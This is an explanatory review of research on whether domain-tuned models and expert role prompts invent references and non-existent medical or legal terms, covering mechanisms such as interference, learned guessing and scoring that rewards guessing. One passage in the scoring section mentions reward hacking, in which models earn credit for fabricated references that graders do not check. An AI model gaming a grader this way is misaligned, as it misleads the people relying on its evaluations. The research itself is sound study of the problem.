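Abu Ahmad and colleagues also express the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Comparing all general models with all science-tuned ones gives a d of 0.22. Between a general model and its tuned partner, d ranges from 0.14 for SciLitLLM 7B to 0.51 for S1-Base 32B. These paired comparisons are a better guide because the overall one includes two Llama 2 models that have no tuned partner. A medium effect can matter in practice, as S1-Base 32B scored lower than Qwen3 8B, a general model a quarter of its size.

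The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, scored highest of any model, but still only 0.451. This may be because search systems often cite web pages, which the software could not confirm since it checked only Crossref. This limitation affects both models in a pair, so it matters less when comparing them.

CiteVal also gives full credit for a real reference that is irrelevant to the topic. In a small sample checked by hand, 10 of the 35 real references were irrelevant, and all 10 were for topics in arts and humanities, the field with the highest CiteVal scores. The sample covered only two models and deliberately included the topics with the best and worst scores, so it doesn't measure how common irrelevant references are. But it shows that a high score in a field doesn't necessarily mean the references are useful.

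### Four ways to tune on science

The seven tuned models come from four families, and only two of these, S1-Base and SciLitLLM, continued training on large amounts of scientific literature. S1-Base trained on 170 million documents, then on examples of scientific reasoning. SciLitLLM trained on about 13 billion tokens of textbooks and journal articles mixed with 11 billion tokens of general text, then on example tasks, including 3 million general ones.

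SciTulu's developers trained it only on example tasks, 70,000 of them about scientific papers, and not on the literature itself. OpenScholar's developers also used example tasks and designed the model to work with a search system covering 45 million papers.

In CiteVal, the models trained on more literature did not consistently have larger falls. S1-Base, trained on the most, had large falls (d = 0.47 and 0.51), but SciTulu 70B, from the family trained on the least, had one just as large (0.49). SciLitLLM had the smallest, even though it was trained on literature. The general text and examples in its training may have helped it keep its parent model's behaviour, but the families differ in too many other ways to be sure.

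The OpenScholar result is also hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the model's search system was on. Abu Ahmad and colleagues say that search probably explains why a web-based check confirmed more of OpenScholar's claims than those of its parent, Llama 3.1 8B. Yet they describe their benchmark as closed-book, meaning that models answer without outside documents. If search was off, they tested OpenScholar without the part meant to supply its references. If it was on, the comparison with Llama combines the effects of tuning and search.

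### Claims in the paragraphs

Before asking for references, Abu Ahmad and colleagues checked the claims in each model's paragraph. They used software to split the paragraph into claims, then asked a language model whether the survey paper or encyclopedia article the topic came from supported each one. The score fell in five of the seven pairs, for example from 0.671 in Qwen3 8B to 0.605 in S1-Base 8B. It hardly changed in the two SciTulu pairs.

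A second check used web searches and covered only three pairs. The score fell from 0.594 to 0.549 for SciLitLLM 7B, fell very slightly for SciTulu 70B, and rose from 0.604 to 0.629 for OpenScholar.

These results are weak evidence about fabrication, because a claim can be true even if a particular survey doesn't mention it, and a false claim about a real material or disease is not a fabrication. The checks were also unreliable. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the first check and human judgments was only 0.05. It was 0.27 for the second, but the human raters were given the same search results as the software, which may have inflated the figure. The human raters did not agree closely with each other either, with a kappa of 0.30.

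### Confidence and assertive wording

Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that science-tuned models are less confident internally but write more assertively. They call this "overclaim", meaning overstated certainty rather than claims to know about things that don't exist. If the pattern were general, it would fit the suspicion that tuning teaches a model to sound like an expert without giving it the knowledge.

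They measured internal confidence by averaging the log probabilities that a model gave to the tokens in each answer it wrote. They measured assertiveness with software that scores the wording of each sentence from 1 to 6. The table converts the average log probabilities back into a typical probability per token.

| Science-tuned model | Typical token probability, parent → tuned | Assertiveness, parent → tuned |
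|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 85% → 80% | 4.77 → 4.82 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 89% → 84% | 4.78 → 4.75 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 70% → 69% | 4.79 → 4.79 |
| S1-Base 8B | 91% → 87% | 4.85 → 4.91 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 89% → 90% | 4.81 → 4.79 |
| S1-Base 32B | 86% → 90% | 4.83 → 4.85 |
| SciTulu 70B | 81% → 84% | 4.79 → 4.80 |

The typical probability fell in the four smaller pairs and rose in the three larger ones. Assertiveness rose in the SciTulu and S1-Base families, fell in SciLitLLM and did not clearly change in OpenScholar. Only SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B became both less confident internally and more assertive, and their assertiveness rose by only about 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

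The conclusion comes from comparing all nine general open models with all seven tuned ones. The nine include the two Llama 2 models that had no tuned partners and so were not in the matched comparisons. Both had high token probabilities and unassertive wording. Without them, the difference between the groups' average log probabilities shrinks by more than half, and the difference in assertiveness by more than a third. Much of the apparent effect of tuning therefore comes from these two models.

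Token probability is also an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge. A model may give a word a low probability only because several others would do equally well. For example, it might consistently output that silver kills bacteria but split the probability of the verb among "kills", "destroys" and "inhibits". Tuning can change how predictable a model's phrasing is without changing its knowledge.

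### Invented medical and legal terms

Jung and Gonen tested models tuned for medicine or law on non-existent terms from the same field. The medical set has 1,102 terms, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis" and "convulorrhea", and the legal set has 725, such as "contempt bonis" and "reversion nullius". They asked the models whether a term exists, what it means, when it originated and where it came from. The rates below are the share of answers that treated the term as real, averaged over these four kinds of question.

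| Field | Parent model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

With thousands of answers from each medical model and nearly 3,000 from each legal one, these differences are far too large to be chance. But there are only three pairs, and two have the same parent model, so we can't tell from them what domain tuning usually does. The legal result is especially hard to generalise because it comes from the only matched comparison of a legal model that we know of. We also know of no matched comparison that measures whether tuning makes a model invent more court cases.

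BioMistral's higher rate may partly reflect a loss of general ability. *Med-HEAL* (2026), which tested five open models on summarising hospital discharge notes, found that BioMistral often failed to follow instructions and wrote unrelated biomedical text instead. BioMistral also had the lowest initial score of the five, 48.1%. If it responds to a question about a non-existent term by describing a real disease, the judge model might not count this as an abstention. The response could still mislead a reader, but BioMistral would not have invented the disease.

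SaulLM's rate may include educated guesses as well as inventions. Many of the legal terms combine genuine legal words, and a model trained on more legal text may be better at inferring what such a combination could mean. A lawyer might guess that "reversion nullius" concerns property that reverts to nobody. As with "levamisole dermatitis", the scoring counts a confident guess like this as a fabrication. Legal vocabulary doesn't help with questions about when or where a non-existent term arose. Results for each kind of question would therefore help to separate guessing from invention, but Jung and Gonen give only averages for the tuned models.

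They also did not test the tuned models on real terms, so we can't tell whether MedGemma became better at recognising invented terms or simply more reluctant to answer. If Gemma 3 accepts 98% of real medical terms as well as 90.1% of invented ones, its d′, the signal detection measure of how well it tells the two apart, is about 0.77. MedGemma accepts 47.2% of the invented terms, so it would have the same d′ if it accepted about 76% of the real ones. It would be better than Gemma 3 at telling them apart only if it accepted more than that. The 98% is an assumption, and the calculation treats the four kinds of question as one, but it shows that even a fall of 43 points could be due entirely to greater caution.

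The parent model also matters a lot. Gemma 3 4B described almost everything it was asked about, so it had more room to improve than Mistral did. Even after tuning, MedGemma treated almost half of the invented medical terms as real. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with no medical tuning, did so for about 11% of the terms in a mixed set from medicine, science and law. The two sets differ but share some sources, and the gap is wide. Someone who wants a model that won't describe imaginary diseases may do better with a cautious general model than with one tuned for medicine.

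### What is different about MedGemma

According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google, which makes both Gemma 3 and MedGemma, largely reused Gemma 3's post-training method for MedGemma and added medical data to both stages. The first stage is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. The second is reinforcement learning. Jung and Gonen probably tested an earlier version of MedGemma, but the report presents much of version 1.5's training data as an addition to the earlier version's, so the basic method is probably similar.

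BioMistral started as a version of Mistral that had already learned to follow instructions, and was then tuned on biomedical text. Tuning in that order could have weakened what the model had learned in post-training, including when to abstain. MedGemma was trained on medicine and assistant behaviour together. This difference could explain why the two medical models moved in opposite directions, and it would also fit BioMistral's trouble following instructions.

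Training in abstention is a less convincing explanation for MedGemma's improvement. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google included training examples that encourage hedging and refusals, and that these improved factual accuracy. MedGemma probably had similar examples if it used the same recipe, but Gemma 3 had them too and still treated 90.1% of the medical terms as real. The explanation must therefore involve something Google added or changed for MedGemma. For example, the medical teachers may have been more cautious about unfamiliar terms, or the added data may have included more questions where the right answer was to express doubt.

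We can't choose between these explanations from the existing results, because MedGemma and BioMistral differ in their parent models, medical data, teachers and order of training. An experiment could tune several copies of one model on the same medical texts and give only some of them examples of declining to answer. Another copy could receive the examples without the medical texts. If that copy improved as much as MedGemma did, the medical knowledge would have contributed little.

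MedGemma also did better than Gemma 3 in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on 131 medical prompts that had reliably made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate. Software agents sorted the errors into seven categories, including false medical facts, unsafe advice, and incorrect, misrepresented or fabricated citations. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma made errors in 65.1% of its answers, and Pan and colleagues report that it did significantly better than Gemma 3 in every category.

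This suggests that MedGemma's advantage extends to larger versions and more realistic questions. But the citation category combines invented references with real ones that the model misrepresented, so the result doesn't measure invention alone. Pan and colleagues also found that the agents were wrong about 18% of the time on examples with known answers. Across all 15 models, the two medically tuned ones, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT, had an average hallucination rate of 64%, compared with 67% for the general models. A difference of three points between groups of unrelated models is weak evidence that medical tuning helps.

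### Comparing medical models with unrelated general ones

Some larger comparisons seem to show that medical tuning considerably increases hallucination. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compares seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The reported test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible general-medical pairs.

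Between 28.6% and 61.9% of MedGemma's answers were free of hallucinations, compared with 87.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, or more than 97% when Gemini was prompted to reason step by step. This is consistent with MedGemma's advantage over Gemma 3, because a tuned model can be better than the one it came from and still much worse than a large commercial one. To learn the effect of tuning, we would need to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with a medically tuned version of itself.

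*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* also defines hallucination broadly, as output that is wrong, inconsistent or unsupported in ways that could change a clinical decision. Physicians who reviewed the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to gaps in knowledge. Putting a patient's symptoms in the wrong order, for example, could be dangerous but doesn't necessarily involve inventing anything.

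*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) has the same problem. On several sets of medical questions, it reports hallucination rates of 44.6% for BioMistral, 55.7% for Meditron and 57.3% for PMC-LLaMA, but only 20.8% for the general model Llama 3.1 8B. Meditron is based on Llama 2 and PMC-LLaMA on the original Llama. Llama 3.1 is newer and stronger than either base model, so it could have hallucinated less even if medical tuning had reduced hallucination in Meditron and PMC-LLaMA.

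On two sets of exam-style questions, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA had error rates of 71% to 75%, and guessing among four options would produce 75%. The models may have been unable to handle the questions at all, in which case their scores are little evidence of whether they would invent a disease. The comparison is still useful for choosing a model, because it suggests that a medical label doesn't make an older model as good as a newer general one. But it can't show how tuning on medical papers would have changed Llama 3.1.

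Researchers outside the companies can make a matched comparison only if they have access to both the tuned model and its parent, so they have mostly tested small open models. The largest pair in any matched comparison of references has 70 billion parameters per model and descends from Llama 2, released in 2023. The three pairs that Jung and Gonen tested have 4 or 7 billion. We can't tell from these studies whether tuning one of the leading models of late 2026 would have the same effect. A larger model might have more room for new knowledge, or it might already have learned most of what is in the field's literature.

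### Whether tuned models learn new names

If tuning reliably taught a model the names in a field, the model would be better able to notice when a name was missing. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much new information a model could recall from its tuning. The model correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled its training data. But it recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names, and it failed every question that required more advanced reasoning about the new material.

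A model that can't recall a rare name from its training data will have difficulty distinguishing it from an invented one. A specialised model would be most useful for rare names, since a general model has already seen the common ones many times. The result comes from one experimental setting and measures recall, not how often the model describes non-existent things. A model might also recognise a name in a question even if it can't retrieve facts about it. Still, we shouldn't assume that training a model on a field's literature enables it to distinguish real diseases or cases from invented ones.

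About 40% of the tuned model's answers also included information from its original training. That information may have been correct, so it isn't evidence of fabrication. But a domain-tuned model can mix the field's literature with what it learned earlier, and a reader can't easily tell which parts of an answer came from which.

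## Why would a model made expert invent things?

Making a model an expert could lead it to invent more for four plausible reasons. Tuning can train the model to answer questions about facts it never learned. A model can recognise a name without recalling anything about it. Scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. Finally, a model that writes like an expert may supply the kind of detail an expert would. Researchers have tested the first two in experiments on general models, while the third rests mainly on a mathematical argument. Only the fourth has support from experiments that gave models expert roles, so most of what follows about role prompts is inference.

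### Training on unfamiliar facts

Training a model on answers it has no way of knowing may teach it to give answers whether or not it knows them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

The researchers first had to find out which facts the model already knew. They used short questions with a single answer, such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?", and asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 others sampled with some randomness. They then used the 170 answers to each question to sort it into one of four categories.

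| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is always correct | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is sometimes correct | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most likely answer is never correct, but some sampled ones are | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then trained copies of the model on sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, when a model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them made little difference. The harm came later, as the model memorised them. A simple formula fits the results well:

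accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here accuracy is a percentage, K is the number of known examples the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half of the training examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

The loss was much larger for a copy trained only on unknown facts, repeated 50 times until it had memorised them all. It answered only 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% for a copy trained only on highly known facts. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Learning unknown answers to "Where is this place located?" could lower accuracy on "Who founded this organisation?". Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

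These experiments measured wrong answers, few of which would count as fabrications. For example, the original model sometimes placed Benedict in Louisiana instead of Hubbard County, but Louisiana is a real place. To link this research to invented diseases and papers, we need to know exactly what the training changes.

### Forgetting facts or learning to guess

Later studies confirmed the basic pattern. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model trained on facts about new individuals learned those facts slowly but quickly got worse on the individuals it had learned about before. Mixing some of the old facts into the training only partly prevented the loss. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence that the names a model learns as answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

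Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with small Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They tested the models on other facts the models had known before training. In the smallest model, accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

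A model might lose old facts because it has learned to guess, because it has run out of room, or because new facts interfere with similar old ones. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of imaginary places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, but its accuracy on the facts it had known fell by 39 percentage points after it learned a million name-like places, and by at most 4 after it learned a million codes.

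The loss shrank as the names became less name-like. With 10,000 imaginary places, it was 10.3 points for name-like names, 7.2 when a code fragment replaced one piece of each name, 3.8 when two pieces were replaced, and 2.1 for pure codes. Before any of this training, the model's internal representations of the more name-like names were also more similar to those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a store in which similar names share some of the same space. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the effect on what it has stored about Milan is roughly

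change in Milan's score for Greece = learning rate × push towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

Learning that a code is in Greece pushes the model toward Greece just as strongly, but the code overlaps little with Milan, so the model still places Milan in Italy. If the model instead learns that many places with name-like labels are in Greece, its score for Greece can overtake its score for Italy when it places Milan.

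New names in a field tend to resemble old ones. Drugs of the same class often share an ending, and disease names often recombine the same Greek and Latin parts. With domain tuning, the interference could therefore be worst in the field the developer wants the model to master. As far as we know, nobody has tested this directly with medical or legal names.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply learn to guess, because both kinds of imaginary place gave the models the same practice in answering. The result does show that interference caused most of the forgetting. However, they tested only questions that the models could answer before tuning. A model that had learned to guess about unfamiliar things could still answer these correctly, so the test would not detect the change. Interference explains why a tuned model might be wrong about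 a real disease, but finding out whether tuning also makes it more likely to describe an imaginary one requires a test with things that don't exist.

### Removing what the model cannot recall

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran such a test. They used Qwen3 4B, a base model, and 3,468 questions with answers from a public collection of conversations. Normally a developer would train the model to imitate those answers as they are. Becker and colleagues first had another model split each answer into separate claims and write five questions about each claim. They then asked the base model each of these questions twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its five questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got one that contradicted it.

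About 79% of the factual claims passed. The other model then rewrote the answers without the claims that failed, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it was left. The trained models answered questions about real and invented concepts from UnknownBench, a test of whether models abstain when they should. The table also includes UNIT, an older method that removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. We calculated the rates and the two signal detection measures from the published precision and recall.

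| Training answers | Real concepts treated as real | Non-existent concepts treated as real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88% | 56% | 1.04 | −0.67 |
| Without low-probability claims | 86% | 62% | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| Without claims the model can't recall | 73% | 34% | 1.05 | −0.10 |

Removing the claims that the model couldn't recall reduced the false-alarm rate from 56% to 34%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a change in the response criterion, c, which means the model had become more cautious. It also declined to describe more than twice as many real concepts as before. Its ability to tell real concepts from invented ones, measured by d′, hardly changed. The added caution may still be worthwhile in a medical chatbot.

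The older method's results are another reason to distinguish wrong answers from fabrications. The method raised the share of supported claims in the model's biographies of real people from 36.0% to 45.1%, but the model described non-existent concepts slightly more often. A method that reduces false claims can therefore leave fabrication as common as before or make it more common.

The rewritten training set also contained refusals, which could account for some of the extra caution. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which every training set had 302 refusals and 1,777 answers. They changed only how many of the factual claims in the answers the model had already learned. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 real people.

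| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported share of claims in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The models were trained on equally many examples of declining, but learned to decline often only when the remaining answers stayed within the base model's knowledge. This is good evidence for the guessing explanation, at least in this one model. If half of the factual claims in the training answers are beyond the model's knowledge, it seems to learn to answer anyway. Answer length complicates the comparison, because answers with only known claims averaged 16.5 claims, compared with 12.6 when none were known. Forgetting and guessing can both happen, since interference damages old facts and unfamiliar claims in the training answers teach the model to guess.

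This could also apply to references, which Becker and colleagues did not test. Suppose a developer tunes a small model on cardiologists' answers, each ending with five references. The model will have memorised few of the cited papers, so from the rest it can learn only that a cardiologist's answer ends with references. This would fit Naboulsi's finding that fabricated citations rose most when models trained on example answers.

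On this account, tuning a model on example answers written by specialists should be riskier than continued training on the literature, which Becker and colleagues consider a better way to add knowledge. The stage of training also matters, because the harm that Gekhman and colleagues measured appeared mostly after five to ten passes through the data. Developers rarely repeat a large body of literature that many times. A role prompt should have no such effect, because it involves no training.

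### Remedies during training

The remedies help to show which part of the training causes the harm. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did leaving out the unknown facts. They also kept the questions about unknown facts but replaced the answers with "I don't know". When half of the training set was unknown, a model fully trained on the original answers got about 39 of every 100 test questions right and 61 wrong. A model fully trained on the replacements got about 34 right and 21 wrong, and abstained on 44.

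Kaplan and colleagues tried to add new facts without losing old ones. Their method, self-distillation, saves a copy of the model early in training and then penalises the model when its probabilities drift from the copy's. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it would have otherwise.

If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, a developer can instead train only its attention layers, which move information between words, and freeze the rest. A model trained this way learned the format of the questions but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it still answered 93.1% of the known ones correctly. Both methods also worked with Alpaca, an ordinary training set of 15,000 instructions and answers. Standard training lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation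 and 0.9 for attention-only training.

A medical developer who wants the model to learn new diseases would presumably prefer self-distillation to freezing. But self-distillation protects facts the model already had, and Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether it makes a model more likely to abstain when asked about an invented disease. Training on "I don't know" and the filtering that Becker and colleagues used both address abstention more directly.

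### Recognising a name without recalling facts

Chatbots often decline to answer questions about people and things they don't recognise. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal signal behind this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it.

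The researchers collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then picked the features that were active much more often on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse, for all four types. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and on "Turquoise Submarine".

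These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest Gemma 2 chatbot, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a well-known player. When they blocked the feature entirely, it declined far less often than usual.

Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, though it did lead the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown after it had declined to answer. The changes were also about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so a small natural change might do much less. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

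Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which has not been trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to refusal. The "unknown" feature also weakens the attention that normally fetches facts about a name, which makes sense if the model has no facts to fetch.

Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model, suggest that it refuses to answer by default. Features that represent being unable to answer are active whenever a user asks something, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responded that it could find no record of Michael Batkin. When researchers artificially switched on the features for known names, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

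The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by a less famous researcher. So recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to switch off the refusal, and because the model couldn't recall anything he had written, it made a plausible guess.

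Domain tuning could make such misfires more common. Tuning a model on medical papers makes thousands of medical words familiar to it, including most of the parts Jung and Gonen combined into their invented terms. "Urodynamic carotid stenosis" doesn't exist, but "urodynamic" and "carotid stenosis" are ordinary medical terms. If the parts are enough to activate the "known" features, the tuned model will describe the term as if it were real.

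This would fit SaulLM and BioMistral, which treated more invented terms as real than their parent did, but it doesn't explain why MedGemma treated far fewer as real. Tuning could also have the opposite effect, by making the model better at recognising whole terms and so at noticing new combinations. We know of no study that has tested this by measuring the same features in a model before and after tuning.

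It is less clear how this mechanism would apply to a role prompt, because telling a model that it is a neurologist doesn't make "Casper-Lew Syndrome" any more familiar. The role would have to weaken the default refusal in some other way, for example by making the "known" features more active for anything that sounds neurological. Measuring the features with and without the role would settle that too, and the model wouldn't need any training.

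Models also invent answers more often for some types of question than for others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on made-up subjects and 15 kinds of relation. A relation is highly linear if one simple formula can convert the model's internal representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. Models were more likely to supply an answer for a made-up subject when the relation was highly linear. One possible reason is that a formula gives a result for any name, real or not, while a fact that the model has to look up in its memory is missing if the subject is made up. The paper offers no direct evidence for this explanation.

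### Familiar topics and obscure ones

The evidence suggests that models invent fewer references on familiar topics, though we might expect more if familiar names can switch off a refusal. Naser describes a study in which Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for references on mental health conditions, some better known than others. About 6% of the references on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28% to 29% of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

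The two findings are compatible because a model needs more exposure in training to recall a paper than to recognise a topic. Depression has an enormous literature, so a model can often reproduce a real reference. Body dysmorphic disorder is well known enough that the model will discuss it, but the training data contains fewer of the papers, and each appears less often. If a condition is missing from the training data, the model might decline to answer. The risk of invention is therefore probably highest for topics in the middle, which are familiar enough for the model to answer but not for it to recall real references.

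Other studies that Naser reviews fit this pattern. One checked 3,451 citations from four models, and when the prompts referred to lower-income countries, more than 80% were hallucinated. In another, more than 30% of GPT-3.5's economics citations did not exist, and the model became less reliable as the prompts became more specialised.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to link errors to facts seen only once in training. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. The share of facts seen exactly once is therefore an estimate of how often a model will be asked about something it has never seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the argument, gives references to non-existent articles as its first example of the problem.

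A specialised literature probably contains many facts that appear rarely in training text, because most papers are rarely cited. Tuning should help with papers that the new training text mentions repeatedly, but it may not help with many others that the text mentions only once. The tuned model would then recognise more topics without being able to cite many more papers on them.

Topic familiarity could also make expert roles look worse than they are. People tend to assign a role when they have a specialised question, and specialised questions lead to more invented references with or without a role. If false references often follow "You are an experienced psychiatrist", the cause may be that the user is asking about rare disorders rather than the role itself.

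### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is unsure should always guess, because a guess might earn a point and can't lose one. Many of the tests developers use to compare models work the same way, so training a model to do well on them tends to train it to guess.

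A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only if its confidence is above t, and the examiner can choose any threshold by setting the penalty.

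For a threshold of 75%, t is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The September 2025 version of the paper gives 2 points for this case, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 80% confident, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. With no penalty, t is 0 and the expected score for answering is positive whenever there is any chance of being right.

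Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, from which Basil and colleagues took the questions they used to test expert roles. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a scale, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some invented content.

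The argument is less straightforward for references. A model has a small chance of guessing a birthday correctly but practically no chance of guessing the title of an obscure paper, so it gains almost nothing by guessing at references, even without a penalty for wrong answers. Such guesses are rewarded only if the grader gives credit without looking the references up, and the reward hacking that Naboulsi investigated depends on this condition.

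Scoring of this kind should encourage guessing in general models as well as expert ones, so expertise should increase invention only if it changes the model's confidence or the threshold at which it answers. There is some evidence that it changes confidence, since *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that models overestimated their performance in expert roles.

Suppose an expert role raises a model's confidence from 60% to 80% while its accuracy stays at 60%. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. It would now answer questions on which it should abstain, losing an average of 0.6 points each time (0.6 − 0.4 × 3). This assumes that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

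Domain tuning could change the threshold. Medical and legal exams are a convenient source of training questions, and if a developer rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones, further training should make the model guess more readily in that field. This is also inference, because the studies that compare tuned models with the models they were tuned from don't separate the effect of scoring from the effects of new facts and new text.

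Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. This could work with or without an expert role, but only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In an OpenAI chart they reproduce, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning. They note that post-trained models, which are the ones people use, may be less well calibrated.

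### Writing what an expert would write

The last explanation is imitation. A base model continues a text in the style of its opening, and a chatbot keeps much of this ability. If the prompt says the writer is a cardiologist, the most likely continuation is something a cardiologist would write, such as drug names, percentages from trials and references to guidelines. The model can imitate these kinds of detail more easily than it can recall the right ones. When it can't recall a trial, a plausible invented name fits the style equally well.

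Unlike the other three, this explanation predicts that both prompts and tuning have an effect. It also predicts that the effect depends on the role. A model given the role of an academic should add more references than one given the role of a nurse, and a model given the role of a carpenter should add few to a medical answer.

Ji and colleagues found that most models gave more unsupported detail when given a role, but the difference disappeared after an adjustment for length. This partly supports the explanation that models in a role write more of the same kinds of detail without becoming more careless about each one. But the study did not compare one role with another, so we don't know whether an academic's role adds more references than a nurse's. There is less evidence that models invent things because they imitate an expert's tone. Among tuned models, we can say only that some science-tuned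 ones wrote very slightly more assertively than the models they were tuned from.

Imitating experts could also reduce invention. A neurologist who has never heard of Casper-Lew Syndrome would probably say so, and a model that imitated neurologists well enough would do the same. In the clearest sign that models act out the limits of a role, Basil and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused questions outside its assigned field for lack of relevant expertise.

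People rarely publish what they don't know. A medical journal prints thousands of descriptions of real diseases and very few statements that a disease doesn't exist. A model that learned from journals how specialists write would therefore have been trained on far more examples of experts describing a disease than of experts declining to describe one. If so, a role such as "an expert who often says when a term is unfamiliar" might reduce invention where "a world-class expert" would not.

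Researchers can also look inside the model for a tendency to invent. In 2025, a team at Anthropic described persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, including hallucination. To find the direction for hallucination, the team asked a model the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one that encouraged it to make up facts and one that encouraged it to admit what it didn't know. The direction was the average difference in internal activity between the two sets of answers. Shifting the model's activity in that direction made it invent more.

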